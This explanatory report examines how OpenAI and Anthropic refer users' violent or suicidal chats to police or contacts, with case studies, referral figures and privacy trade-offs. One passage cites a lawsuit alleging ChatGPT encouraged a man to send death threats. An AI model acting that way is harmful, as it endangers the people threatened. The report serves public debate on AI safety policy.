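In May 2026 OpenAI's reporting led to the arrest of a 25-year-old financial analyst in Palm Beach County, Florida. According to a police affidavit quoted in Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, he had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which informed the local police.

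The fullest account is on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays USA Today's reporting on a Florida man who described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the police. An officer who read the file, which contained two months of the man's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, saw signs of rehearsal and planning. Police visited the woman, who was 21, to check that she was safe, and found that she had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. Prosecutors charged him with three felonies carrying up to 25 years in prison. In August he pleaded guilty in return for eight years' probation, with no prison time and no felony conviction on his record.

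This is the strongest public example of a useful referral, because the woman's screenshots confirmed the threat independently of the chat. The man had also told ChatGPT that she did not know about his threats to kill her, so the chat included information she lacked. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyers later said he owned none, according to a Korean report, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). Nobody can say whether he would have attacked her.

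The alert may have reached local police too late. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates his statement that he would kill her "by the end of this month" to a March conversation. If that date is right, his deadline had passed weeks before local police received the file, and she was unharmed because he had not acted. The public accounts don't separate the time OpenAI took to notice and review the messages from the time the FBI took to pass them on.

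The case also provides little evidence about the looser criteria. The man had named his victim, described a weapon and a place, and set a date, so he should have met OpenAI's old threshold too. Testing the looser criteria would require referrals in which the user mentions no target or date, and none of the published cases is clearly of that kind.

### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also reported users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a man in San Francisco who told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police at 9 am the following Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson said the safeguards had worked as intended. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early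 September the police had not arrested him.

In the second case, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring software picked up the statements, a human team reviewed them because they were so severe, and the company reported them. Deputies arrested her at home. She told investigators that she uses AI like a diary. She faces a felony charge under a state law on written threats of mass shootings.

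Anthropic took more than three days to report a threat against its chief executive. If the delay came from a weekend without reviewers, the company has the same gap in cover as Sona had, with higher stakes. If reviewers spent that time checking whether the threat was real, the delay may have been reasonable. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because, as Brinsa points out, Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. Its privacy policy allows but does not require disclosure where the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property.

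Telling a chatbot about one's plans also differs from threatening the target. Neither of these users appears to have sent the threat to the people it named, and nobody would have seen it in a paper diary. But a sheriff who learns that someone has written about shooting his staff, and then about getting a gun, cannot reasonably wait to find out whether she meant it.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

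On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not publish the countries or agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, the figure for any earlier quarter, or the number of users or conversations behind the total.

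The figure shows that referrals have become routine, at more than two a day, or about one for every 4.5 million of OpenAI's 900 million users. But OpenAI's published information doesn't show how often it is right. If police found a real danger in 150 of the 200 cases, most people would want the company to continue, and perhaps to refer more. If they found one in only 20, officers looked into about 180 people without finding a real danger.

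OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one of them about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The information went from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's justice ministry. Police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. That puts his arrest at about 20 June, so this referral was not among the 200 made in the third quarter.

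OpenAI publishes a breakdown of the government requests it receives, but not of the reports it makes to police on its own initiative. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives the number of requests it received in the second half of 2025 and the number in which it disclosed data. It received ten emergency requests from governments and disclosed data in one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. At that rate, OpenAI now contacts police on its own initiative about 14 times as often as police contact it in an emergency.

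OpenAI is due to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months after that, but it has not committed to including particular figures. The most useful would be the number of accounts that staff reviewed for violence, the number they referred to police, what the police found, and the time from the first threatening message to the referral. The information on police findings will be incomplete because police often won't share results. OpenAI could also have outside experts review a sample of the accounts that its reviewers decided not to refer, to look for cases like Tumbler Ridge before an attack happens.

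Courts and prosecutors may force companies to disclose more. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena for OpenAI's policies on users who threaten others or themselves, and on reporting crimes, with the dates of every change since March 2024. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a private lawsuit over OpenAI's response to a flagged account. The woman suing alleges that OpenAI's software deactivated her former partner's account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons". Her lawyers say the company then refused for months to do what a judge ordered in less than one business day.

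### Who reads the chats, and who stops writing them

The case for alerts is that a chatbot may be the only place where someone mentions a plan, but privacy is a concern because people may mention it there precisely because they expect nobody to find out. The Chinese commentary on the Florida case argues that users who fear monitoring will censor themselves, making those who most need help harder to find. It offers no data, though researchers who study self-injury have similar worries about phoning participants after every report.

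Therapists have faced the same conflict between confidentiality and safety since the 1970s, when California's supreme court held in the Tarasoff case that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. But a therapist normally explains the limits of confidentiality at the first session and knows the patient well enough to tell a fantasy from a plan, while a chatbot user gets the explanation in a privacy policy. American law lets a company voluntarily disclose messages in an emergency but sets no safety standard for when it should, so each company chooses its own threshold.

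Human review itself intrudes on users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations are, because people at outside firms read millions of them without consent. The suit covers more than safety review, but safety review raises the same concern, since a person has to read the chat to stop a false alert from reaching the police. The more chats are flagged, the more private conversations strangers read, and most flags lead to no further action. At Gaggle, the school monitoring company, reviewers read about 320 items for every emergency call.

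Reviewers see the whole conversation, but in both the Florida and the Brazilian case, investigators received only what the user had typed. The Brazilian's lawyer objects to this. Without the chatbot's replies, a user's messages can look like a plan when the chatbot was writing a story with him or proposing the next step. Investigators also can't see whether the chatbot encouraged the user, which matters because the stalking complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man to send death threats. OpenAI may have legal reasons for sending only one side, but an officer deciding whether to visit the user needs both.

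Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether safety and privacy are opposed. They mostly aren't in Trusted Contact, because the user chooses the recipient in advance and the notice leaves out the chat. Parental alerts are harder to defend on those grounds, since a parent can be the cause of a teenager's distress. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) adds that parents still face limits on what they can monitor and that age-estimation software makes mistakes. Users don't consent to police alerts, so most of the dispute over safety and privacy should be about those.

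People who object strongly to monitoring can also download a model and run it at home on a suitable computer, where no company sees the conversation. A company is unlikely to detect them at any alert threshold, so the gains from closer monitoring will come mainly from people who did not think about their conversations being read.

### A death that only ChatGPT had warning of

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and she had recently used the word depression. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know that she was thinking of killing herself. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry on Rottenberg's laptop. ChatGPT had recommended 988, the American crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

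Her death is the best argument for alerts. The people around her were close and attentive, but they didn't know she was in danger. A two-sentence notice that quoted nothing from the chat would have told them. It might not have saved her, but her mother would at least have known what to ask about. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained person, and that these tools don't do that. In tests, too, chatbots often recognise a crisis but leave out a step towards help.

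Yet today's alerts might not have reached anyone. She was an adult, so parental controls would not have applied. Trusted Contact did not exist yet, and it would have worked only if she had switched it on, which someone who hides her despair from everyone she loves might well not do. OpenAI has also admitted that ChatGPT's safety training can weaken in long conversations, though its separate monitoring software might still have flagged hers.

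An alert without her consent would have avoided these obstacles, but the privacy argument against it is serious. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. If so, had she known that it might inform her family, she might have told it nothing, leaving her parents no better informed, or she might have said something to her therapist instead. One case can't show which. But her case does undermine the assumption that confiding in a chatbot is valuable in itself and must be protected in all circumstances, because months of it brought her no help from a person.

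Users currently have to find Trusted Contact in the settings ahead of time. A middle course would be for ChatGPT to offer it when someone first mentions suicide, and to ask whether they would like help telling a particular person, such as their therapist. This would require no secret disclosure. Some would refuse, but people who would never have looked for the feature might accept.

Only OpenAI could test whether such offers make people less likely to mention suicide to ChatGPT. It could show the offer to a random half of users who have never mentioned suicide, leave the other half with the present settings, and compare how many in each group later mention it. If 0.15 percent normally mention plans or intent in a week, detecting a fall of a tenth would take about a million users in each group. No clinic, school or mental health app that flags people at risk has that many users, but it is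 a small fraction of ChatGPT's. People who had started talking to a friend might also write less to the chatbot, so OpenAI would have to ask some users whether this explained a fall.
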